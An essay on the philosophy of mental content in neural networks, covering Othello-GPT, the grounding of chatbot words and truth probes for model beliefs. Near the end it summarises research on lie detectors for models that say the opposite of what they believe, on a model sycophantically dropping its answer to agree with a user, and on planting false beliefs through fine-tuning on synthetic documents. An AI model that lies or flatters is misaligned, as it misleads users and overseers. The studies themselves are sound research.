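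The edits are strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, particularly when the edited board is impossible, because the network can't then be relying on positions from its training. But it may not use only that representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, that the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. When most squares are full, a shortcut may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the board representation late in a game still changed the predictions in the right way, so the network seems to use both the representation and a shortcut.

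Millière and Buckner also think Othello-GPT is a paradigm case of exploited structural correspondence, which in Shea's theory means that a system uses relations among its inner states that mirror relations among things outside. This seems less certain, because the edits show that the network uses information about each square, but not that it uses any relation among the 64 states, such as neighbouring squares having similar activations. The same question arose about the map in the frog's tectum. If the network has learned separate rules for separate places on the board, as the evidence about rules of thumb suggests, it may be using 64 correlations rather than a map.

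Structure alone would also not settle what the network represents. Reflecting an Othello board across its diagonal leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so a network's inner relations fit the mirror-image board just as well. This is a small version of Putnam's swap. We can rule out the mirror image because the token for a particular square affects some activations and not others, but that is a fact about information, not structure.

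### What would count as a mistake

A state could pass both of Harding's tests and still be only a link in a causal chain. To misrepresent the board, it must have the function of matching the board. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give states such functions, as evolution does in teleosemantic theories. The training algorithm kept weights that produced states matching the board because this improved the network's predictions. On a theory like Millikan's, the later layers are the consumer of these states, and they find legal moves when the state for each square matches that square on the board.

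On this view, an activation edited to represent a white disc as black is false, just as a frog's state is false when an electrode triggers it with no food nearby. An activation can also represent a board that no legal game could produce, because its content is determined by the code for each square.

The network's states might instead represent the list of moves so far, or which continuations are legal. The list of moves is an unlikely content for the network trained on random games, since it treats different routes to the same board alike. Legal continuations are harder to exclude, because two boards nearly always differ in some legal continuation. The square-by-square code is evidence that the states represent the board, since changing the state for one square produces the right changes to a whole set of moves. But choosing between these contents is like choosing between "food" and "small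 dark moving thing" for the frog, and a theory that leaves the content of the frog's state somewhat indeterminate will probably leave the content of the network's states indeterminate too.

Millière and Buckner propose a way to check whether misrepresentation caused a particular error. Their example is a model that writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the activations encode "plural", researchers can make them encode "singular" without changing anything else. If the model then writes the right verb, that is evidence, though not proof, that it had misrepresented the subject.

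We can apply the test to Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves. Suppose it predicts a move to F5 that would be legal only if the disc on E5 were the opponent's, but the disc is the player's own. If the probe reads E5 as "yours", and changing the activations so that it reads "mine" makes the network drop the move, then the network probably misrepresented the board. If the probe reads E5 correctly, the error is in how the network selected the move.

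Balogh and Jelasity carried out something like the first half of this test in chess. One of their attacks used moves chosen to make the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. In networks with ordinary next-token training, only 14 to 39 per cent of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. Most of the errors therefore don't seem to come from the network getting the board wrong and then choosing a move that would be legal on that board. Either the networks were not using the board the probe decoded, or they were using it badly.

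### Content as a gloss

Egan rejects the assumption behind the discussion so far, that some natural relation gives the network's states their content, and rejects it even for the brain. On Egan's account, computational theories of the mind primarily describe mathematical functions. David Marr's theory of vision, for example, includes a filter that calculates how sharply light changes across the retinal image. The filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently. Similarly, in one theory of how people reach for objects, the brain subtracts one vector from another, and a mariner could do the same subtraction to set a course.

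Descriptions such as "represents an edge" or "represents the position of the hand" are then a gloss that theorists add to explain how computing the function helps a creature see or reach in its actual surroundings. The gloss depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. Noam Chomsky goes further and denies that it is meaningful to ask what a frog's "representation of" a fly is about. Egan objects that Chomsky's view makes every intermediate state of an intelligent system a representation and loses the link with the abilities the science is trying to explain.

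On this view, Othello-GPT transforms lists of numbers, and researchers describe some of those lists as a board to explain why the output is legal in Othello. The experiment with scrambled names fits this view well, because the calculation was the same whichever names the squares had. The view also makes it less important to choose between "the disc on E5 is mine" and "these continuations are legal", since each description may suit a different purpose.

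However, researchers used the board to choose which activations to edit and to predict, correctly, what the network would do on boards that can't occur in a game, so it is more than a convenient way to present results they already had. Egan could reply that a complete mathematical description would have yielded the same predictions. It would, but a complete physical description of a frog would also predict what the frog does, and most theorists don't conclude that the frog represents nothing. The successful edits are good evidence that the network has states that correspond to the squares, but they don't settle whether that correspondence, together with a history of training, is enough for content that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Egan's view gives no special reason to doubt that it is enough in a machine, because it treats the states of the human visual system in the same way.

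## Chatbots trained on text, and whether they refer to the world

Othello-GPT has to keep track of 64 squares and a few rules. The language models behind chatbots learn from text about dogs, uranium and elections, and it is much harder to say whether any of their states or words are about those things. The leading chatbots now also process images and use software, but a model trained only on text is the clearest test case because it is connected to dogs only through what people have written.

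In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains symbols only with more symbols, so the learner never connects any of them to things like horses or trees. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could get their meaning from something besides other symbols, without relying on an interpreter.

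Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem a new form in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers both islanders itself. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learns what the messages mean, and that a language model never learns what its training text means. They also expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, drop that part because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version, the islanders may never notice the change, and the question is whether the octopus's replies mean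 anything beyond what the islanders read into them.

### Words and inner states

A printed sentence can be about whales with only derived intentionality, and a chatbot's sentences might likewise be about whales even if none of its inner states are. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a chatbot can satisfy theories of how words get their meaning even if it fails theories of how mental states get theirs.

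Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a model's internal states are about the world, and that its sentences get their meaning from the states that produce them. If so, a reader can misunderstand a chatbot, just as one person can misunderstand another. They don't claim that the model understands its words or knows anything. On their view, cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

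### Indirect links and selection in training

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things. They may mean that a model connects its state for "dog" with an image of a dog, with its states for words like "pet", or with a database of facts about dogs. They may also mean that two speakers have come to use "dog" in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that all these links join one representation to another, so they leave open how any of the representations connects with dogs. Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols with sensory representations, which has the same drawback. Referential grounding, by contrast, is a link between a representation and the thing it is about. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for it:

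1. The state stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to the thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

A text-only model can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. Even word order carries some information about the world. Writers tend to mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and English speakers say "here and there", with the nearer place first. The model's link with enriched uranium runs through people who handled it and wrote about it. Most people's link with it is no closer, but their thoughts are still about uranium. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge a substantial difference, since people depend on others for some of their links with the world, while a text-only model depends on people for all of its links.

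Such links are easy to find, since every effect carries some information about its cause, so the second condition does most of the work. Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, which they call pre-training, and then fine-tune it, which means that they train it further to answer in ways people prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on fine-tuning for factual accuracy, and give a simplified case:

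1. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods.
2. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.
3. Inner states that help the model produce true answers therefore persist.

Suppose many people write online that Sydney is the capital of Australia. After pre-training, a model might answer "Sydney" because that is a likely continuation. The judges prefer "Canberra", and the algorithm strengthens the internal states that lead to that answer. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, training favours these states because they carry correct information about Australia, and carrying it becomes their function. If the model later says "Sydney", it has made a mistake about Australia, not just chosen an improbable word. A model that often makes such mistakes can still have states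 about the world, just as a frog's state can represent food even if it often occurs when no food is present.

Because this account depends on history, a version of the Swampman case applies to it. If a computer filled a new model with random weights that happened to match a trained chatbot's exactly, the two models would give the same answers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the new model's states would be about nothing until some further training gave them functions. This doesn't apply to ordinary copies of a chatbot, because their weights come from the trained original.

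### Cameras and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a chatbot doesn't need a camera or a robot body to solve the grounding problem, since fine-tuning can solve it with text alone. They also argue that neither addition would be sufficient, though many people expect it to be.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a model with pictures is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Training connected vectors for pictures with vectors for words, placing a photograph of a dog close to the words "a photo of a dog" and far from other captions. They see no obvious pressure on CLIP to track anything beyond what the matching requires. Their example of a model with a body is SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate system moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what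 the model's states are about.

The argument about SayCan is convincing, because a tracking theory provides no grounds for assigning a state new content when neither its causes nor its history has changed. The argument about CLIP is weaker. Photographs of dogs are paired with captions about dogs because there was a dog in front of the camera, so tracking dogs would be an efficient way to match them. Coelho Mollo and Millière use similar reasoning when they suggest that predicting text can sometimes select for states that track the world, so it is hard to see why they should doubt that matching images to captions can do the same.

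### What the training rewards

In 2021 Patrick Butlin used a theory based on functions to argue that language models' outputs are probably meaningless. As Grindrod explains it, predicting the next word is a task about words, so a state that helps with it has the function of tracking how words follow one another. Butlin has since changed his position. Grindrod supports the original point by imagining a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words stand for nothing. The model would still predict the language well and could write more of it.

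This example shows that success at prediction doesn't guarantee reference. It leaves open whether prediction can sometimes lead to reference, because dogs help to explain how people use the word "dog", whereas nothing outside the artificial language explains its patterns in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second argument relies on this difference. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which tracks the state of the board. They make this claim only for limited domains, since a game has fixed pieces and exact rules and most conversation has neither. Still, a narrow training goal needn't rule out content about the world. Evolution favours frogs only for leaving offspring, yet a frog's states can still represent food.

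Grindrod also finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content, because the abilities that make people wonder whether chatbots mean anything come mainly from pre-training, and fine-tuning adds relatively little. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content doesn't depend on impressive performance, since quite simple animals have states with content.

That reply is fair, but fine-tuning can give a function only to states that affected the answers judges saw. If no judge ever saw an answer about a certain minor medieval king, it is unclear why the model's state for that king should have the function of tracking him. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument covers only the domains in which fine-tuning has emphasised accuracy. The argument would cover more domains if fine-tuning acted on a general mechanism for recalling facts, much as one rule gives content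 to bee dances that no bee has performed before. Whether it does is an empirical question about how these models work.

The judges create a further problem because they compare answers with their own beliefs about Australia, not with Australia itself. If most of them thought the capital was Sydney, training would strengthen "Sydney". The state that leads to "Canberra" survives because it matches the facts and therefore the judges' beliefs, which results in a reward. As with the antelope's haemoglobin, selection favours the whole chain, so the state might represent either that Canberra is the capital or that the judges think it is.

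Children also learn from adults who are sometimes wrong, and nobody concludes that a child's concept of a bird is about adults' opinions. But unlike a text-only model, a child can look at birds and discover that an adult was mistaken. Some training avoids relying on the judges' beliefs by checking answers automatically, for instance by running a program the model has written. This works well for programming and mathematics, but much less so for questions about dogs or elections.

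### Ancestry and contact

Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that theories based on selection work for frogs because frogs meet conditions that chatbots don't. A frog learns from the world and starves if it gets things wrong. A language model learns from text, and training favours it for producing acceptable language. Only the human judges have contact with the world, so the model's standard of correctness comes from them.

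Cojocariu adds that having something among your causes is different from being in contact with it. When a fly leaves, the cells in the frog's visual system stop responding. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but the weights don't change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a chatbot from Earth to Mars. Gravity there is 38% as strong as on Earth, so "heavy" gradually takes on different associations for them, and "outside" comes to suggest a deadly near-vacuum. The chatbot keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

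That would be terrible advice, but it would still be about going outside. If a relative on Earth who knew nothing about Mars made the same suggestion in a letter, everyone would agree that the relative was referring to the outdoors and was wrong about it. Aboutness can't always require present contact either, because people think about Aristotle without any. Cojocariu also compares the chatbot to a map that was drawn from other maps and never checked against the terrain. Such a map can be out of date, but it is still a map of that terrain.

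Cojocariu could reply that human thoughts about Aristotle use other concepts, such as PERSON and TEACHER, which people acquire by meeting persons and teachers. A text-only model has no such concepts to start from. Coelho Mollo and Millière in effect accept this. They describe the model's states as complex representations that draw on more basic ones, which in this case are in human heads. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a system can get all its content in this way. Tracking theories don't obviously rule this out, since a long causal chain can connect a state to what it represents, and selection can favour states at the end of such a chain. But philosophers developed these theories for animals that have basic representations of their own. The dispute is also partly about consciousness, because Cojocariu thinks grounding begins with an organism's experience of the world.

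### Conceptual roles in language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply to the octopus thought experiment by denying that reference is the key to meaning. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine could exist. Their main example is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Nobody who learns the term considers all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill argue that its meaning comes from the role stamps play. Roughly, people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

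On this view, a model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "letter", "payment" and "delivery" has learned an important part of its meaning. Text can teach these relations because people's concepts shaped it, just as someone can learn about gravity from measurements of the Moon's movement, which gravity produced. Piantadosi and Hill mention a text-trained model that recovered important features of how colours are arranged by similarity, and research that matched words in different languages just by lining up the arrangements of their vectors. Harnad's learner might therefore get further than expected, at least with a second dictionary in a familiar language. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, which is part of the role of "coconut", but it knows other parts, much as people meant something by "water" before they discovered that it is H2O.

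Word statistics differ from inferences. "Salt" makes "pepper" more likely, but people don't infer that there is pepper because there is salt. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, although being hot rules out being cold. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to the roles in Ned Block's theory, or only simulate them without the standards that make some inferences correct. They also note that Block's roles include links with perception and action, which language models don't have in any straightforward sense.

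Whether a model makes inferences depends on what it does with the statistics. In a trained network some states lead to others, whereas a table of how often words occur together makes no inferences. Suppose a model reads that Felix is a cat and then treats Felix as an animal. If researchers change the relevant state from "cat" to "oak" and the model begins to treat Felix as a plant, the original state was playing part of the role that Block described for CAT. Experiments can therefore show how far a model's roles resemble human ones. They can't show what makes an inference correct, but functional-role theorists have trouble explaining that for people too, as in the puzzle about plus and quus. A clearer difference from people is that the states of a model trained only on text lack links with perception, which matters much more for "coconut" than for "and".

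Even if a model's words had perfect inner roles, those roles would not determine what the words refer to. Before anyone knew chemistry, writers on Earth and Twin Earth could have produced exactly the same texts. Two models trained on those texts in the same way would have identical weights and inner roles. Yet one would have learned "water" from people who drank H2O and the other from people who drank XYZ. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so they can say that both models grasp most of what "water" means. To say which liquid each model's word refers to, they would have to add a causal link.

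### Inherited names

Saul Kripke's account of names provides such a link for words without assuming anything about inner representations. Someone names a thing, and other people pick the name up. Each later use refers to that thing because a chain of uses leads back to it, even if the speaker's beliefs about it are false, as in Kripke's example of Moses. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer this way too, provided the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right chains. On this approach, "water" refers to H2O in one of the two models and XYZ in the other.

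Kripke added that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as before. Otherwise, if someone named a dog after Fidel Castro, people who called the dog would be referring to the Cuban leader. It is doubtful that language models have such intentions, and Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to explain how models could refer without them. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because it makes the model continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks that even mechanical repetition can pass reference on, citing cases in which people refer to something involuntarily.

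In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a speaker's intentions are essential to what their words mean. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. What she said still seems false, so her intention determines what "bat" meant, rather than her listeners' interpretation. They extend the point to words with only one meaning in each dialect. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" may be talking about a shoe or the trunk of a car, depending on whether they are speaking Canadian or British English. Since Hattangadi and Schoubye think language models lack intentions of this kind, they conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing.

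The example of Sita shows that listeners don't settle what a speaker's words mean. But something less than an intention might determine which of two meanings a word has. A language model's vector for "bat" changes with the surrounding words, and the model's state when it writes the word may lead it to continue with wings or cricket. Researchers could test this by switching the state and seeing whether the continuation changes. Hattangadi and Schoubye would say that such a state isn't an intention, and they may be right, but it performs part of the role that seemed to require an intention in Sita's case.

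Grindrod avoids appealing to intentions by using Ruth Millikan's theory of language, on which a word survives because its use benefits both speakers and hearers. Sentences that state facts, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A new use of a word has its usual meaning if the word's history of use helps to explain why someone, or something, produced it. Such a history does not help to explain a sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand. It does help to explain a language model's output, because the model produces a word based on what it has learned about when people use it. Grindrod denies that this is true of a very simple program that looks only at the previous word. But that program also depends on past use, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

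Grindrod also draws on Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who can meet the bearer of a name and add to what the community knows from those who only rely on existing information. A text-only model is in the second group with respect to everything, as everyone alive today is with respect to Aristotle. On this view, a chatbot's words can refer, but the chatbot still depends on people who have seen the things it writes about, which makes the view an appealing compromise with Bender and Koller.

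### Newly coined names

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make the even more modest suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, somewhat like a library, and that their sentences get their meaning from the human text they learned from. This explains how a chatbot can use "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle but, as they recognise, it doesn't easily explain how a chatbot could refer to things with new names. A chatbot can draw a castle out of keyboard characters, name one of its towers "Brimble" and then answer questions about Brimble. No human text connects that name with that tower, because the tower didn't exist until the chatbot drew it.

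Lederman and Mahowald respond by extending their view. On the extended view, a chatbot has beliefs and intentions if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes them to it, and it can then intend "Brimble" to name the tower. Pepp suggests that naming the tower may require only a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind.

A tracking theory offers another answer. Stories and conversations constantly introduce new names, so training favours a general ability to connect a new name with whatever it was introduced to name. A state produced by this ability could be about the tower even though the tower is new. This would account for Brimble without any intentions, but some of the chatbot's inner states would then have content of their own, so the chatbot would not be merely like a library.

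### Robots, and agents with several parts

SayCan's language model learned nothing from the robot's movements, but some newer systems learn perception and action together. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's own joints and records of its actions. At least some of these systems' states persist because they help the robot change the world in the right way. If a state helps a robot pick up cups, success depends on whether the cup leaves the table, not on any judge's beliefs. The state also responds to the cup while the robot is looking at it, which provides the contact that Cojocariu thought was missing. But when training only rewards a robot for copying recorded human movements, success again means matching what people did.

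Cojocariu would still object, because organisms meet things one at a time, from a particular place and with something at stake, whereas developers train machines on large batches of data. This difference doesn't seem to matter to a tracking theory, since selection can act on a batch as well as on a series. Another objection is that the theory now attributes content too easily. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how such a robot differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune to guide successful behaviour. A tracking theorist can accept that a controller has a state about something such as the temperature of a tank. The robot would differ in how many things it represents and how flexibly it uses those representations. A robot's training with cups also gives no reason to think that its words for uranium or democracy are better connected to the world, because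 nothing in that training depends on uranium or democracy.

Many chatbots are now parts of larger agents, which combine one or more language models with search, stored notes and programs that carry out actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, the part that makes plans, or the whole loop as it runs over time. Consider an agent that looks up a train, writes "leaves at 9:14" in a file and reads the file an hour later to plan a journey. The file resembles a traveller's notebook, so its content may derive from the system that uses it, but the search gives the agent a new link to the railway. If the timetable changes, so does the text that reaches the model. This partly answers Cojocariu's complaint that a model's states never change with the world.

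Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of an agent may get their content from different histories. If developers trained the language model alone and added the search and the file later, selection acted only on the model. If they trained the whole agent to book the right train, that training could also have selected states that exist only when the parts work together. The contents may not match human concepts, since training might favour a state that groups things in a way that helps with prediction or reward but that people have no word for.

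The table sets out what each account implies for a chatbot trained on text alone and then fine-tuned by human judges.

| Account | Are its inner states about the world? | Do its words refer to things? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: indirect links and selection | Yes, in some domains | Yes, when such states produce them | Whether training kept the states because they carry information about the world |
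| Cojocariu: experience of the world | No | Only for people who have the experience | Whether the system has met things for itself |
| Piantadosi and Hill: conceptual role | They have much of the meaning of human concepts | Reference is optional | Whether relations among its states resemble those among human concepts |
| Mandelkern and Linzen: inherited chains | Left open | Yes | Whether it belongs to a linguistic community |
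| Grindrod: the history of words | Probably not | Yes | Whether the past usefulness of words explains why it produces them |
| Lederman and Mahowald: the library view | Only if it has beliefs and intentions | Yes, but new names require intentions | Whether the words come from human text, and what best explains its behaviour |
| Hattangadi and Schoubye: speakers' intentions | It lacks the intentions that words need | No | Whether it can intend one meaning and not another |

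## Truth probes, and whether a language model has beliefs

A chatbot could have states that are about Canberra without believing anything about it, because states with the same content can be different attitudes towards that content. One person may believe that there is coffee in the kitchen, while another only hopes or imagines that there is. Language models process false sentences as readily as true ones, so a state that represents the Moon as made of cheese doesn't show that the model believes the Moon is made of cheese.

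On a popular view, functional role determines which attitude a state is, and something else, such as causes or evolutionary history, determines its content. Schwarz, in *Mental content and functional role*, attributes this view to Fodor and Dretske, among others, and argues against it. Suppose a state makes a person do whatever they believe will get them coffee, but its causal history gives it the content that horses can fly. It isn't a desire for coffee, because it has the wrong content, and it isn't a desire, belief or hope about flying horses, because it does nothing that such states do. Schwarz concludes that there is no such state, and that functional role must therefore help to determine content.

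The objection is strongest against theories that mention only causes. On Papineau's theory of desire, by contrast, a state whose function is to get people coffee couldn't be about flying horses. A state's functional role doesn't fully determine its content, as the Twin Earth cases showed. But as Schwarz points out, a person's behaviour rules out most hypotheses about what they believe and want. If that is right, evidence about what a language model's state does is evidence about both its content and whether it is a belief, a desire or some other attitude.

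### Looking for a truth direction

We can learn what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a representation of truth. By this they mean a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, and whose marks help determine what the model writes.

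Truth probes work much like the linear probes for the Othello board. Researchers feed a model many true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the final token, which can draw on everything before it. They then train a probe to estimate whether each statement is true:

probability of "true" = σ(w · (h − m))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, and m is the average of these lists over the training statements. The list w contains the probe's weights for the numbers in h − m, and σ converts the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true statements score high and false ones score low. Researchers call w a "truth direction".

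Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that such probes rely on what the model has learned. In a trained model, their probes perfectly separated true statements about animals from false ones. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the probes did little or no better than guessing.

It is harder to tell whether a probe has found truth or something that accompanied truth in the training statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained very accurate probes on statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned to recognise something like a simple, positive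 sentence from Wikipedia.

On well-settled questions, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to check online and that most Westerners believe, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy on such questions which of these properties it detects. This resembles the puzzle about what the frog's state represents.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

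| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer | The model marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | The marks fit together logically and survive rewording | If it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true, it also marks "Two is smaller than seven" as true |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the marks works for every subject | A probe trained on cities also works for numbers |
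| Use | The model relies on the marks when it produces text | If researchers switch the mark on "Umbrellas keep people dry" to false, the model stops recommending an umbrella |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because a main reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They compare this with Donald Davidson's view that anyone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things. Requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than true might be better philosophically, but it would be much harder to test.

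Researchers can test a model's coherence even on questions nobody knows the answer to. For example, a coherent model shouldn't mark both "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the uniformity requirement is partly a convenience for researchers. A model that tracked truth differently for each topic would still have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of belief. People presumably have beliefs whether or not their brains mark them all the same way. Failing the uniformity test is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use test.

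### Negations, sums and characters

Bao and colleagues argue that probes failed on negated statements because of the models, not the probes. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a newer and much larger model. However, Bao and colleagues counted any result better than chance as a success, which is a low standard.

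Results also depend on which layer of a model researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of a smaller Llama model. In some early layers, the probes classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly but got nearly all the negated ones backwards. In the middle layers, they did well on both. One explanation is that the early layers represent the association between Paris and France, and the effect of "not" is represented only in later layers.

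The wording of the statements doesn't explain the better results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a program given only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the program did no better than chance on negated statements about Spanish translations, while probes of two Llama-2 models were right 96 and 99 per cent of the time. But there was a clear failure of coherence when probes trained on "larger than" statements were tested on "smaller than" statements. They were right 7 per cent of the time in one model and 55 per cent in a larger one.

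Probes also have trouble when a model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements about how many cities on a list are in a certain country. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the activations for the longer lists did distinguish true from false, but along a different direction. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement changed the direction almost completely.

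These results are evidence against uniformity, but weaker evidence against the idea that models have beliefs. A person who reads that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 has no belief about whether it is true until they work it out, and the researchers did not check whether their models could do the harder tasks.

A direction can also meet one condition but do poorly on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but it failed when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to have a doctorate. A probe trained on all these cases at once worked on all of them, so there is a fairly uniform truth direction. But when the researchers pushed activations along this direction,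 the model's answers became slightly worse, whereas pushing along directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore contain a general signal of truth without relying on it much.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found more favourable evidence that models use truth directions. They moved a model's state for a premise along a truth direction to see whether its state for a related conclusion would move too. Their results suggest that such directions help carry information from premises to conclusions. However, surrounding sentences that were irrelevant to the statement's truth often changed the probes' readings.

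Role-play tests the difference between belief and pretence more directly. An actor playing a conspiracy theorist still believes that astronauts landed on the Moon. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject well-known facts. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers by the same character. The failures alone don't show whether the probes miss beliefs that the models keep while acting or the models have no beliefs apart from those of the character.

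A proper test of a lie detector requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been given a reason to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

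### Planting a false belief

Another approach is to try to give a model a false belief and test how closely the result resembles a real belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince a Llama model of 24 false claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They put each claim in the prompt, edited the model's weights directly, or trained the model further on 40,000 artificial documents written as if the claim were true. Then they tested the model on related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim.

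Direct editing rarely affected the related tasks. Prompted models used the claim but often abandoned it when challenged, and their internal states differed from those for real knowledge. Models trained on the documents used the claim, defended it and often had internal states like those for real knowledge. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

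*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the benefits of this training from a prompt. The researchers trained a model on documents that agreed with whatever facts its prompt supplied. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still dropped the belief when someone argued with it over several turns.

These experiments test more of belief's functional role than a probe can, because people use what they believe in tasks that don't mention it. Resistance to argument is a more doubtful test. Someone who reads that cakes bake at 450 °F and then hears good reasons to doubt it should change their mind, but that doesn't show they never believed it. The internal differences are better evidence that the prompted models were only going along with the claim.

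### Whether models act on what they represent

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, regardless of its internal states. Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske require inner states with the right contents and roles. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether models meet the representationalist requirement, because researchers can examine a model's states directly.

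Goldstein and Levinstein argue that being limited to writing text doesn't rule out beliefs and desires, because a human who could act only through text could still have them. They also describe models playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously played the second role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a large job into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails.

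On the other hand, a user's prompt sets an agent's goal, and many agents begin each session with no memory of the last, though this matters less for those that keep notes. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means.

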